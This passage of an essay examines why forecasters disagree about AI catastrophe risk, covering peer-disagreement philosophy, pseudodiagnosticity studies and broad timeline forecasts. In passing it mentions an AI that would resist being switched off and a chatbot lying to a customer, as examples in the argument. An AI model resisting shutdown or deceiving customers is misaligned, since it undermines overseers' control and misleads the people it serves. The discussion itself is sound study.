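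Small differences at each step can produce a huge difference at the end. Suppose seven things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, will get 21% overall. Someone who gives each a 38% chance will get 0.11%. These results are close to the two groups' final forecasts, although neither person thinks any single step is certain or absurd. Settling one of their disagreements would hardly change their conclusions. If they agreed on 60% for one step, the first person's forecast would fall to 16% and the second's would rise to 0.18%.

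Several concerned participants reversed the sceptics' argument. They agreed that long chains of events are improbable, but thought survival depended on one. One of them called the sceptics' approach "default-success" and their own "default-failure". The same difference in framing separates Carlsmith's low estimate from Soares's high one. In this project, each side thought the other's prediction required an improbable chain of events, so each could find the other's argument weak for the same reason. The sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out the argument that survival depends on such a chain.

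The evidence for a general difference in outlook is the weakest of the four sets. It consists of patterns the organisers noticed in what people wrote, and they did not test whether the same people would disagree about theoretical arguments on other subjects. The patterns may also come from how the organisers chose the groups. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who earn that status largely by making good short-range predictions, often based on how frequently similar things have happened before. The concerned group included many people whose work is to think through unprecedented situations. A study that compared concerned and sceptical superforecasters, or concerned and sceptical safety researchers, could show whether outlook differs with opinion about AI among people in the same profession.

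The main result may also depend on selection, because Rosenberg and colleagues wanted people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than most. The AI researchers Gates interviewed seem to have been easier to persuade, but probably few of them had a forecast to defend. The 22 forecasters are probably a good guide to what happens when well-informed opponents meet, but not to what happens when an undecided person hears both sides.

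### What a track record could settle

A few of the tournament's shorter-range questions have since been settled. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached a gold-medal score. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more.

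That is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' estimates of how soon AI will reach a given level. It also weakens the sceptical argument that AI can't become dangerous enough by 2100, but it has much less bearing on the rest of the sceptics' case. The sceptics in the later project already expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century. Their low forecasts also depended on how hard it is to kill everyone, what goals an AI would have and how society would respond. A mathematics medal is about as likely if they are right about those things as if they are wrong.

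The sceptics did not always expect less of AI than the concerned group did. They gave a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI would solve at least one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, while the concerned group gave 10%. If an AI does so in time, the sceptics will have made the better forecast. But the median concerned participant would then put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%, both close to their final forecasts in the study.

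Most of the project's questions can't receive a final "no" before 2030. By then it will be clearer which group predicted the decade better, but still uncertain how much weight to give that result when judging their views on 2100. Suppose an observer gives each group a 50% chance of being right about 2100, and thinks that whichever is right has a 60% chance of also doing better on the 2030 questions. Learning which group did better would raise the observer's confidence in that group to 60% (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). Nobody knows whether 60% is the right figure. Most research on forecasting skill covers predictions of two years or less, and when researchers followed experts' predictions for 25 years, accuracy fell sharply with time.

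## Should disagreement with capable people lower one's confidence?

The concerned and sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks on each other's arguments could state them accurately but hardly changed their own forecasts. One sceptic, though, doubled a very low forecast after noticing that most people had given higher ones. This person took the higher forecasts as a sign that the sceptic's own might be mistaken, without having found a new argument. Philosophers disagree about when people should change their views for this reason, and by how much.

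Your *epistemic peer* on a question is someone about as well placed as you are to answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists what this depends on, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. Two people can be peers without matching on every item, as long as their advantages balance out.

A peer's disagreement is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how reliably you judge evidence. For example, a benchmark result is direct evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. If a careful person has studied the same result and drawn the opposite conclusion, their disagreement is evidence about whether you have interpreted the result correctly.

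### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same priors must assign the same probability to an event if, after each has received some information, their probabilities for it are *common knowledge*. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50% for some claim, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence. Ana's has a likelihood ratio of 4, so she says 80%. Ben's has a ratio of 1/2, so he says 33%. Ana knows where Ben started, so she can work out from his answer how strong his evidence was without seeing it. She multiplies her odds of 4 to 1 by 1/2 and gets 2 to 1, or 67%. Ben multiplies his odds of 1 to 2 by 4 and also gets 67%.

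In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. They write that honest disagreement is impossible on this theory, but add that Aumann needed strong assumptions to prove this.

If Ben had started at 10% instead, he would have said 5%. He and Ana could still learn everything from each other's answers, but Ana would end at 67% and Ben at 18%.

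Shared priors are the condition that fails most clearly in the AI debate. The sceptical and concerned forecasters did not even agree on which side was making the extraordinary claim. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic in practice.

Bostrom and colleagues add that it can be difficult to make everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge. The forecasting project came close, because participants gave numbers for a defined event and discussed them. In public, many writers never state a probability, and those who do may have different catastrophes in mind. Bostrom and colleagues also list common knowledge that everyone is rational as a condition, and people who suspect each other of wishful thinking don't meet it.

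Two people can therefore disagree about AI indefinitely without either being dishonest or illogical. But they still have reason to take each other's views into account. Ana can learn something about Ben's evidence from his 5%, and real people, unlike those in Aumann's theorem, also have to consider that they may have reasoned badly.

### The case for giving ground

Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* (2009) describes a case in which you and a friend often eat out, add a 20% tip and split the bill in your heads. When your answers have differed in the past, each of you has been right equally often. Tonight you get $43 each and your friend gets $45. Many people agree that you should now be about as confident in her answer as in yours. The *conciliatory* position is that many real controversies are like this, so people should become much less confident when they find that their peers disagree.

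Lowering your confidence when a capable person disagrees with you may take it below 50%, because you could both be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, two students know that when their answers to a maths problem differ, each is right 40% of the time and both are wrong 20% of the time. A student who learns that the other has a different answer should therefore be only 40% confident in their own. The concerned and sceptical sides could also both be wrong about AI.

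The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2007 that favouring your own answer has an absurd consequence. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge. You disagree about 100 of them, and each time you give yourself a 70% chance of being right. You should then expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would conclude that you are the better judge without having checked any results. Someone who settles every dispute about AI in their own favour can likewise come to believe they have the better track record without checking who was right.

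Christensen also argues that lasting disagreement among experts in a field suggests they aren't forming their beliefs reliably, because reliable methods tend to produce agreement. A member of the field then needs some reason to consider themselves an exception. A reader of Seth Herd's post on motivated reasoning applied this to AI. The reader wrote that experts' probabilities of doom run from 1% to 99%, so evidently nobody knows, and that many experts seem to have forgotten this.

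Conciliation can raise a person's confidence even when the other person is less confident. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident about the same dosage. The doctor should become more confident, because the colleague's conclusion is further evidence that the dosage is right.

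When people do need to compromise, the middle may be unclear. At the end of the forecasting project, the median probability of catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The table shows two ways to combine these figures. Averaging by ratio treats an increase in odds from 1:1,000 to 1:100 as equal to an increase from 1:10 to 1:1.

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging odds by ratio |
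|---|---|---|
| Both groups give the two estimates equal weight | 10% | 1.7% |
| A sceptic gives the concerned estimate a weight of 5% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| A concerned person gives the sceptical estimate a weight of 5% | 19% | 16% |

Averaging probabilities suits someone who thinks one of the two estimates is right but doesn't know which. With this method, a sceptic who gives the concerned group a small chance of being right has to raise their forecast about ninefold, while a concerned person who does the same for the sceptics hardly moves. Averaging by ratio changes each person's odds by the same factor, only about 1.3. Two people who agree to give both estimates equal weight could therefore still disagree about the result, which is 10% by the first method and 1.7% by the second.

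### The case for standing firm

The *steadfast* position is that people can often keep their confidence when a peer disagrees. One attraction is that it avoids widespread doubt. Almost any opinion about politics, economics or philosophy has intelligent, well-informed opponents, and many people find it hard to believe they should suspend judgement on all these subjects.

In a second version of Christensen's restaurant example, you work out the bill on paper, check it in different ways with a reliable calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful but says she keeps getting $45. Many people feel that in this case you should lower your confidence only slightly, if at all.

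Thomas Kelly's main argument for standing firm is that it matters who read the evidence correctly. In a case Christensen adapts from him, Rita and Wayne are equally reliable and study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 80%. Rita arrives at 80% and Wayne at 20%. If both move to 50%, they seem to have ignored the evidence, because they would have reached 50% whatever the evidence supported.

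In 2005 Kelly argued that a peer's opinion should make no difference to what you believe. The peer formed the opinion from evidence you already have, so giving it weight would count that evidence twice. Those who think disagreement should lower your confidence answer that a competent person's assessment is additional evidence. If a forensic expert examines the evidence in a trial and thinks it points to guilt, the jury has learned more than it would from the evidence alone.

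By 2010 Kelly had moved to a middle position, in which both the original evidence and other people's opinions count. He still rejected simply splitting the difference. If the evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, and two people who misread it as supporting 70% and 90% settle on 80%, their agreement doesn't make 80% reasonable.

Christensen accepts this but doesn't think it refutes conciliation, because someone can respond properly to new information and still hold an unjustified belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jack, who hears a bump at night and irrationally concludes there is an intruder, although his pets usually make such noises. When he searches upstairs and finds nobody, he infers that the intruder is downstairs. That is a sensible response to the search, but he still has no good reason to believe in an intruder. Wayne's move to 50% can likewise be the right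 response to Rita's disagreement without making up for his earlier mistake.

Kelly identifies a real difference between Rita and Wayne, but it is hard to use as advice. Wayne also thinks he has read the evidence correctly, so advice to stand firm when he is right would lead him to stand firm too. How much a person can learn from their own sense that an argument is strong is a separate question.

Kelly's opponents may also be wrong to assume that only one response to the evidence is reasonable. If several are, a peer's disagreement may not mean that you made a mistake. Several responses could plausibly be reasonable in the case of AI, where people start from different priors. Even then, a probability of 0.1% or 90% might not be one of them.

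### Judging an opponent independently of the dispute

Most conciliatory philosophers rely on a requirement called *Independence*. As Christensen states it, when you assess another person's belief to decide whether to change your own, you should set aside the reasoning behind your own belief. Otherwise, if you calculated $43 and a friend who is normally as good at sums as you are got $45, you could conclude that she was wrong simply because the answer is $43.

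Some people in the AI debate say that their opponents can't be their peers because the opponents' arguments are so weak. Suppose a sceptic finds it implausible that an AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off. The sceptic decides that anyone who accepts this claim must reason poorly, and so gives no weight to the many capable people who do. But the two sides disagree partly about whether the argument for this claim is good. The sceptic therefore counts the same prior twice, first in judging the argument and again in dismissing the people who accept it.

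People can't tell whether their opponents are peers or poor reasoners just from finding their arguments weak. The fair-minded believer in the earlier example was right to think that a typical opposing argument was probably unsound, and she would have thought so even if the people making it were exactly as capable as she was.

The equal weight view is the strongest conciliatory position, and Weatherson, a critic of it, points out how much it demands. When you disagree with a friend, you have normally already considered their reasons and found them unconvincing, or you would have agreed. Under this view, you should still move toward your friend's opinion.

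Independence still leaves many grounds for discounting an opponent. The person may have misreported how a model was trained, failed to read the work they criticise, or made poor forecasts on questions that have since been settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. A novice with no opinion can consider the arguments without breaking Independence, but this is much harder for someone who has already taken a side.

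Finding someone's answer absurd can sometimes be a reason to trust your own more, too. If you think the bill comes to $28 each and your friend says $280, you can reasonably favor your answer. Elga explains that, even before doing the sum, you could have predicted that if only one of you found the other's answer crazy, that person would usually be right. But if your friend finds your answer equally crazy, and each of you has been wrong about half the time in such cases, you lose that reason. The AI debate looks more like this second case, since prominent people on both sides find the other side's arguments absurd.

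Kelly objects that Independence requires people to set aside too much. Someone who knows a great deal about the Holocaust may meet a denier who is ignorant of the evidence. Kelly doubts that the knowledgeable person would still have enough reason to dismiss the denier after setting aside everything that supports their own belief.

Christensen suggests a weaker requirement, under which you would have to lower your confidence only if an independent assessment gave you strong positive reason to think the other person is likely to be right. You have no such reason in the denier's case, but you often do in disagreements about AI, because many people on both sides know the technology, have read their opponents' work and have good records in research or forecasting.

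### When a dispute covers many linked questions

Elga himself thinks that the equal weight view requires less compromise in real controversies than it seems to. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible, and also about whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from very ill infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, which gives her reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann sets all of those questions aside as well, she may have no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is, and so no basis for considering her a peer.

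Christensen reports an objection to this. Ann may know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. If Ann thinks these qualities help people most in answering hard questions, she can form some opinion of Beth's reliability without first settling any of the disputed questions.

The AI debate partly fits Elga's description. An estimate of when powerful AI will arrive depends on what benchmarks measure, whether AI can speed up its own research, and whether intelligence is one general capacity. An estimate of the danger also depends on how hard alignment is and how governments will respond. Someone who thinks the other side is wrong about most of these questions has the same reason as Ann not to regard them as peers. Most of the sceptical forecasters expected to ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers, which suggests they did not regard those researchers as peers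 on this question.

But people who disagree about AI have more common ground than Ann and Beth. The podcast guests in Truong and colleagues' study mostly accepted the same facts, and the *AI 2027* writers agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about much of the next few years. Some of the linked questions have also been answered. When AI models reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, everyone, whatever they thought about extinction, could see that both groups of forecasters had expected it later.

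The two sides can more easily agree on whose judgment to trust about AI timelines, at least over the next several years, because they can compare forecasts with results. They have much less to go on for the risk of extinction by 2100. Anyone who gives more weight to superforecasters' short-range records than to safety researchers' years of study, or the reverse, is already taking a position on how far to trust long theoretical arguments, which is one of the things the two sides disagree about.

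Linked questions can also make an opponent look less reliable than they are. If you think someone is wrong about ten questions, but all ten of their answers follow from the assumption that intelligence is a single capacity, you have counted one disagreement ten times. Both sides can also say that their opponents are wrong about all the related questions. That may be a reason for both sides not to defer, but it doesn't justify confidence on either side.

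### Can deep study justify confidence?

Readers of Herd's post discussed whether someone can study a question so thoroughly that they no longer need to worry about expert disagreement. Herd had written that everyone's confidence is probably too high, on most things, most of the time. One commenter agreed but was annoyed by how confidently people dismiss the possibility of justified confidence. The commenter believed a person can be reasonably confident about a number of questions even though well-meaning experts strongly disagree.

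Herd answered that people are often right to be confident about narrow questions, but that they tend to extend that confidence to the larger questions that depend on them. He said he would expect someone to be overconfident precisely when experts strongly disagree. He asked whether the commenter was thinking of disputes in which one side's arguments were obviously bad. He wrote that such disputes exist, but that people claim to have found one much more often than they have.

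The commenter had in mind people who deeply understand the arguments on all sides and can see even the flaws that aren't obvious. The experts in these cases need not be foolish. The commenter agreed that this is rare and that most people who think they have managed it are wrong, but thought it still worth trying. People should be very suspicious of their own confidence, but not "infinitely suspicious", because the details of the question can sometimes outweigh the suspicion.

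The two positions are close, and a calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose only one in ten people who believe they have found a decisive flaw in an expert's argument have really found one. If that is all you know about yourself, your confidence should be 10%. You then show the flaw to the expert, who withdraws the argument. If experts do this 60% of the time when the flaw is real and 3% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 20, and your confidence should rise to 69%.

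Feeling surer of the flaw would not have been equally good evidence, since the nine people who are wrong may feel sure too. In the restaurant, a calculator can justify your confidence because it is known to work. The largest questions about AI have no comparably reliable check, and opponents may have studied the arguments just as deeply as you have. The commenter's case is strongest for narrower claims, such as whether a particular experiment supports its conclusion, where both sides can examine the supposed flaw.

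General advice to be less confident won't suit everyone either. Another of Herd's readers took a short calibration quiz, which compares people's stated confidence with how often they are right, and turned out to be quite underconfident.

### Conciliation applied to itself

Philosophers disagree with their peers about conciliation, the view that people should become less confident when their peers disagree with them, so those who accept it seem to have a reason to doubt it. Christensen, who is sympathetic to the view, thought that opinion was divided about evenly and concluded that he should not be highly confident in it. This can make the position unstable. If he becomes less confident in conciliation, he has less reason to lower his confidence in other disputes, and he may then decide that he lowered it too much in this one.

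Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argues that a fully conciliatory view fails because it can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself. He recommends moving toward the other side's view on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exception may look like special pleading, but it removes the contradiction.

Christensen replies that much weaker principles have the same problem. Suppose you think casually about something for ten minutes, then learn that many cleverer and better-informed people have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite view. Almost everyone would say you should become less confident. But if enough such people rejected that principle, it would require you to become less confident in the principle itself. Any view that gives other people's opinions any weight could face this problem, so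 that is a poor reason to ignore those opinions. The wider debate continues, and Justin defends the conciliatory view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, after another philosopher had written its "obituary".

### When everyone defers to everyone else

The number of people who disagree with you matters only if some of them have thought for themselves. Christensen compares 117 people who independently reject a claim with a group of 117 in which 116 took one person's word for it. The independent group gives you much more reason to reconsider.

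Suppose the opinion of one careful person has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent opinions would have a combined ratio of about 58, enough to move an undecided person from 50% to 98%. If the other nine had copied the first, the combined ratio would still be 1.5, and the undecided person should move only to 60%. AI researchers read the same essays and talk to one another, so the number who share a view probably overstates how much independent thought supports it.

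Conciliation can make this worse. If people adjust their estimates towards those of their peers and then publish only the adjusted figures, the next reader will count the same judgements several times. The agreement will look like confirmation, and an error that everyone copied will be harder to notice. Herd suggests that people publish two estimates, one based on their own view of the arguments and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. A reader could then combine the first kind without counting anyone twice, although he admits that nobody can fully remove the influence of people they respect.

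People can also defer in their actions while keeping their own beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues consider groups in which any one member can go ahead with a plan that affects everybody, such as scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery. If the plan is harmful and each of five people independently has a 16% chance of judging it beneficial, there is a 58% chance that at least one will go ahead. One of their remedies is to "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist who still favours publication could argue for it, vote for it, and then accept the majority's decision.

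## Can people recognise that their own evidence does not discriminate?

Learning that capable people disagree may lower someone's confidence without showing them anything wrong with their own reasons. If they examine those reasons directly, they might notice two things.

An observation does not discriminate between two views if it is about as probable on both. Someone worried about AI may take a chatbot's lie to a customer as a sign of what more powerful systems will do, until she remembers that people who see AI as an ordinary technology also expect unreliable products to mislead customers.

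People would find the other side's arguments weak whichever side were right. That feeling is evidence of being right only if it is more common among people who are right. In a hypothetical example, 95% of people who are right about some large question have the feeling, as do 90% of people who are wrong. With 100 people on each side, 185 have the feeling and 95 of them are right, so someone who knows only that they have it has about a 51% chance of being right. Of the 15 people without the feeling, 5 are right. On these figures, finding the other side's arguments strong would lower an even chance of being right to 33%, so it is much more informative than finding them weak.

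Nobody has measured how often people who are right about AI, and people who are wrong, find opposing arguments weak. The two rates may well be close, since a fair reader with a firm opinion will rate most opposing arguments as unsound even when her opinion is mistaken. In the argument-swap experiment, people often rejected reasons they had written themselves. Finding opposing arguments weak would be better evidence of being right if it were less common among people who are wrong. If only half of them did so, it would raise the probability of being right from 50% to 66%.

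People can discount their feeling that the other side's arguments are weak without discounting their own evidence. The feeling may tell them nothing more even when their evidence is excellent, and people whose evidence fits both views may never have thought the other side foolish.

### Asking about only one side

In 1979 the psychologist Michael Doherty and his colleagues gave the name *pseudodiagnosticity* to the habit of choosing facts that can't separate two hypotheses, then drawing a conclusion from them. This habit would stop people noticing when an observation fits both views. In their experiment, participants imagined they had found an old pot and had to work out which of two islands it came from. They could look up only some of the figures showing how common its features were on each island. The overwhelming majority chose figures that did not let them compare the islands.

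Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the task with 167 students. The pot had a wide mouth and a curved handle, and each island had registered about 1,000 pots. Stickers hid these four percentages, and the students could peel off two:

| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Pots with a wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
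| Pots with a curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Wide mouths and curved handles were both slightly more common on Shell pots than on Coral pots. A student who peeled off both Coral stickers learned that most Coral pots had each feature, which made Coral look like a good answer. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a feature's figures from both islands. For the wide mouth, the ratio is 66/61, or about 1.08 in favour of Shell. Even all four figures together make Shell only 55% likely, if the features are independent.

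Someone who peeled off two stickers at random would get a matching pair a third of the time. On the first of four such problems, only 20% of one group and 26% of the other chose a matching pair.

After each problem, the students learned which island was right. The second group also had to peel off a third sticker, which always completed a matching pair. By the fourth problem, 71% of this group chose matching pairs. In the first group, 33% did, the rate expected by chance.

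The extra sticker mainly helped students who had just been wrong. Of the 39 students who had chosen an unmatched pair on the first problem and named the wrong island, 22 switched to a matching pair on the next. Of the 20 who had chosen an unmatched pair but named the right island, only 3 switched. In the group without the extra sticker, all 41 students who got the third problem right with an unmatched pair chose an unmatched pair again on the fourth. At the end, only 28 of the 167 students could explain why they needed the same feature from both islands.

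The students who improved learned within minutes that they were wrong, and saw the figure they had left out. People in the AI debate seldom get feedback this good. A forecaster may wait years to learn whether a forecast was correct, and if it was correct but made for a poor reason, the forecaster will trust that reason more.

### When people do compare

People often choose useful evidence when they can see how common it is under each of two possibilities. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment by Skov and Sherman about two kinds of creature on an imaginary planet, Gloms and Fizos. Participants could see that 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wore hula hoops, while 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos ate iron ore. When asked what they would like to know about an unidentified creature, they strongly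 preferred questions about features like hula hoops, where the two percentages were far apart.

They do much worse when they have to realise that a figure is missing. In one of the 1996 problems, a friend lives in a brick house worth over $100,000, on either Street X or Street Y. On Street X, 81% of the houses are worth that much. Participants could ask for one more figure. Across three problems of this form, only 45 of 155 students asked for the figure needed for the comparison, in this case the share of expensive houses on Street Y. The largest group, 69 students, asked for a second fact about the first hypothesis, such as how many houses on Street X were brick. The instructions stated that the percentages need not add up to 100, so students had no reason to assume that the share on Street Y was 19%. Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an earlier study, only 11 of 65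 advanced medical students chose the figure needed for the comparison in both diagnostic problems.

In another of the 1996 experiments, Doherty and colleagues told 62 students that a creature was a Glom and showed them how common each of its four features was among Gloms and among Fizos. The students could choose four of these eight figures to convince a sceptical colleague. Only 14 chose two matching pairs, each giving the figures for one feature in both groups, and 32 chose no matching pair. Most of the figures they chose were about Gloms.

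The colleague would then have heard true facts about Gloms, but often with nothing to compare them to. Someone who reads an essay about AI can be in the same position if the writer explains that their theory predicts what a model did but doesn't say how likely the same behaviour would be if the theory were false.

### Is the usual choice a mistake?

In the standard version of the task, participants already have one figure and choose one more. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the choice psychologists had called a bias is often the best one. In a medical example, a patient has two symptoms and one of two equally common diseases. The doctor knows that 65% of people with disease A have the first symptom, but knows none of the other percentages and thinks each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

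Disease A is 57% likely at this point. If the doctor asks how common the first symptom is in disease B, the expected chance of a correct diagnosis rises to 62%. If the doctor instead asks how common the second symptom is in disease A, it rises to 65%. Asking about the second symptom helps more because the answer can count more strongly against disease A. If only 10% of people with disease A have the second symptom, disease B becomes 79% likely. If 90% of people with disease B have the first symptom, disease B becomes only 58% likely.

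If the known figure is below 50%, it is better to ask about disease B. Participants' choices in earlier experiments followed this pattern: 59% of them asked for another fact about the same hypothesis when the figure was 65%, and 57% asked about the alternative when it was 35%. Someone who always asked about whichever hypothesis looked likelier would make the same choices, so Crupi and colleagues do not conclude that people are good at choosing evidence.

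Their calculation assumes that the figures for the two hypotheses are unrelated. That was a poor assumption for the pots, because the two islands' percentages were close together. It is a poor assumption for AI too, because both sides have built their views around the same history, so an event that is probable on one view is often probable on the other. The calculation also has the doctor fill in each missing figure with a neutral 50%, but someone in a dispute may assume a much lower figure for the other side.

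Others have questioned how general the effect is. In *Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?*, Bond, Ormerod and Ball (2013) tested 150 people online. In the simplest problems, choices were uneven when participants had to pick a hypothesis, but not detectably so when they had to estimate how likely each one was. The unevenness also seemed to disappear when the researchers mirrored the layout, which changed the position of the known figure. In *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions*, Anderson and Doherty (2023) reported three studies using a task meant to avoid these disputes. People again tended to seek nondiagnostic information, though some fairly consistently preferred diagnostic information.

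How often people choose badly therefore depends on the task, and critics are right that asking about one's own hypothesis can be a sensible way to search. The better-supported finding is that people use a comparison when they can see it but often fail to look for it when they can't. That is enough to cause trouble in the AI debate, where nobody shows people how likely each piece of news would be if the other side were right.

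### Why the missing figure is hard to notice

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. Some participants read all the information, while others read about half of it, selected to favour one option. Those who read half had no sign that anything was missing, and they thought their information was about as adequate as the other group thought theirs was. What they had read strongly influenced their recommendations, and they expected most other people to agree with them. Many changed their recommendation when they later read the rest, so they were not especially stubborn.

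Psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward describe a more general obstacle, which they call *naive realism*. People tend to believe that they see the world as it is, and that any reasonable person with the same information will agree with them. They can then explain disagreement by supposing that the other person is uninformed, reasons badly or is biased. These explanations leave out the possibility that the evidence doesn't favour either view. Once two opponents have exchanged their information, they can no longer blame their disagreement on a lack of it, and each may become more convinced that the other is irrational or dishonest.

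People have trouble correcting for this because they suspect their own judgement less readily than other people's. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read how the tendency to do so could have affected them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate. Someone in the AI debate who reads about asymmetric assessment may likewise recognise it in the other side but not in themselves.

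Even a person with none of these tendencies can misjudge whether an observation is diagnostic. She must estimate how probable the observation would be if the rival view were true, and for that she needs to understand the view as its holders do. Suppose an AI system does a month of an engineer's work without help. A concerned person had given this a probability of 0.6 on her own view. She believes sceptics expect progress to stall, so she gives it 0.05 on theirs. The likelihood ratio is 12, which would raise her confidence in her own view from 50% to 92%. But the sceptics she has in mind expect capable systems with slow effects on society, and would have said 0.5. With their figure the ratio is 1.2, and her confidence should rise only to 55%.

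Nearly all of her new confidence came from a number she made up on behalf of people she disagrees with. To correct it she would have to study their view, but she has good reason not to study a view that she thinks events keep refuting. The sceptic can do the same thing in reverse by assuming that people who fear AI expected a disaster by now.

She could ask the sceptics for their number, as long as they give it in advance. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor was useful because it set out beforehand what both camps expected.

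### The comparison with evolution

The main objection is that people dismiss each other's arguments even when the evidence is overwhelming. Biologists find creationists' arguments against evolution weak, and many creationists think the same of biologists' arguments for it. If mutual dismissal showed that the evidence favoured neither side, biologists would have to give up a well-supported theory because some people reject it.

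The objection is right, so nobody can infer from the scorn on both sides of the AI debate that the evidence is balanced, or that the truth lies somewhere in the middle. But the feeling that the other side's arguments are weak is still poor evidence that they are wrong. A biologist's sense that creationist arguments are weak is poor evidence for evolution, because a creationist has the same sense about biologists' arguments. Biologists don't need to rely on that sense, because there is a great deal of other evidence for evolution.

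That evidence includes findings that would be surprising if each species had been created separately. Other great apes have 24 pairs of chromosomes and humans have 23. If they share an ancestor, two chromosomes probably fused in the human lineage. Geneticists found the remains of two chromosome ends in the middle of human chromosome 2, where a fusion would have left them. In 2004 palaeontologists looking for an animal between fish and land vertebrates found one, *Tiktaalik*, in Arctic rocks they had chosen for their age. A creationist can say that the creator made things this way, but would have said the same if chromosome 2 had no such remains and the rocks held no such fossil.

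Evidence of this kind accumulates quickly when it comes from independent sources. Five such findings, each ten times as probable if evolution is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of 100,000. Nearly all biologists accept evolution, including many religious ones who might have preferred another answer.

The largest questions about AI don't have evidence like this. Specialists are divided, the dispute is mostly about systems that nobody has built, and events that both camps expected can't favour one view over the other by a factor of ten, let alone 100,000. Some narrower questions are more like evolution. For example, there is now strong evidence that current methods can reach a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, however many people once thought they couldn't.

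Both sides may see themselves as the biologists in this comparison. To support that, each side would need to name observations that its opponents had said were unlikely beforehand, and that bear on the disputed question rather than just a related one.

### Broad timelines

Someone who accepts that their evidence can't settle when powerful AI will arrive should give a forecast that reflects this. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

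Ord gives two reasons for giving a wide range of dates. The first is that well-informed people from many fields disagree so much that a narrow range would mean thinking it very unlikely that some of them see more clearly than you do. The second is that many of those people have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

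When people give their AI forecasts as a single year, they hide how much those forecasts overlap. Ord believes both that AI could transform the world within a few years and that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Two people who each made one of these claims would sound like opponents. But the first is stressing the early dates because they would matter so much, and the second is describing where most of the probability lies.

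Admitting uncertainty doesn't allow people to plan for whichever date they like. Ord compares someone who does so to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts also consider that outcome credible. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is also a mistake, because by then it will be too late for most preparations. He recommends preparing somewhat more for AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, while continuing work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field.

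People who accept Ord's wide range can still disagree about what to do. Some reject this mixture because work aimed at early arrival may do more good. They argue that the near future is easier to plan for and probably more dangerous, and that much of that work would still be useful if AI came later. Others say that time spent on research meant for a long wait would be wasted if the wait turned out to be short.

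A second objection is that it is unclear what he is forecasting. AI that could take over the world and AI that doubles the rate of progress might arrive many years apart, and people may argue for years about whether either has arrived. More exact definitions have problems too. A forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on how hard the last few are to automate, which matters little to someone who wants to know how long there is to prepare.

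People who recognise that their evidence is weak need not end up with a broad forecast. Evidence that does not discriminate between views leaves people with their priors, so someone with a narrow prior would keep it. Ord argues for widening it because capable people disagree, but this will not persuade those who think they can keep their view when their peers disagree. A broad forecast also has a drawback for someone who does have good evidence, because a narrower one gains more credibility when it turns out to be right.

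### Reporting support for and against

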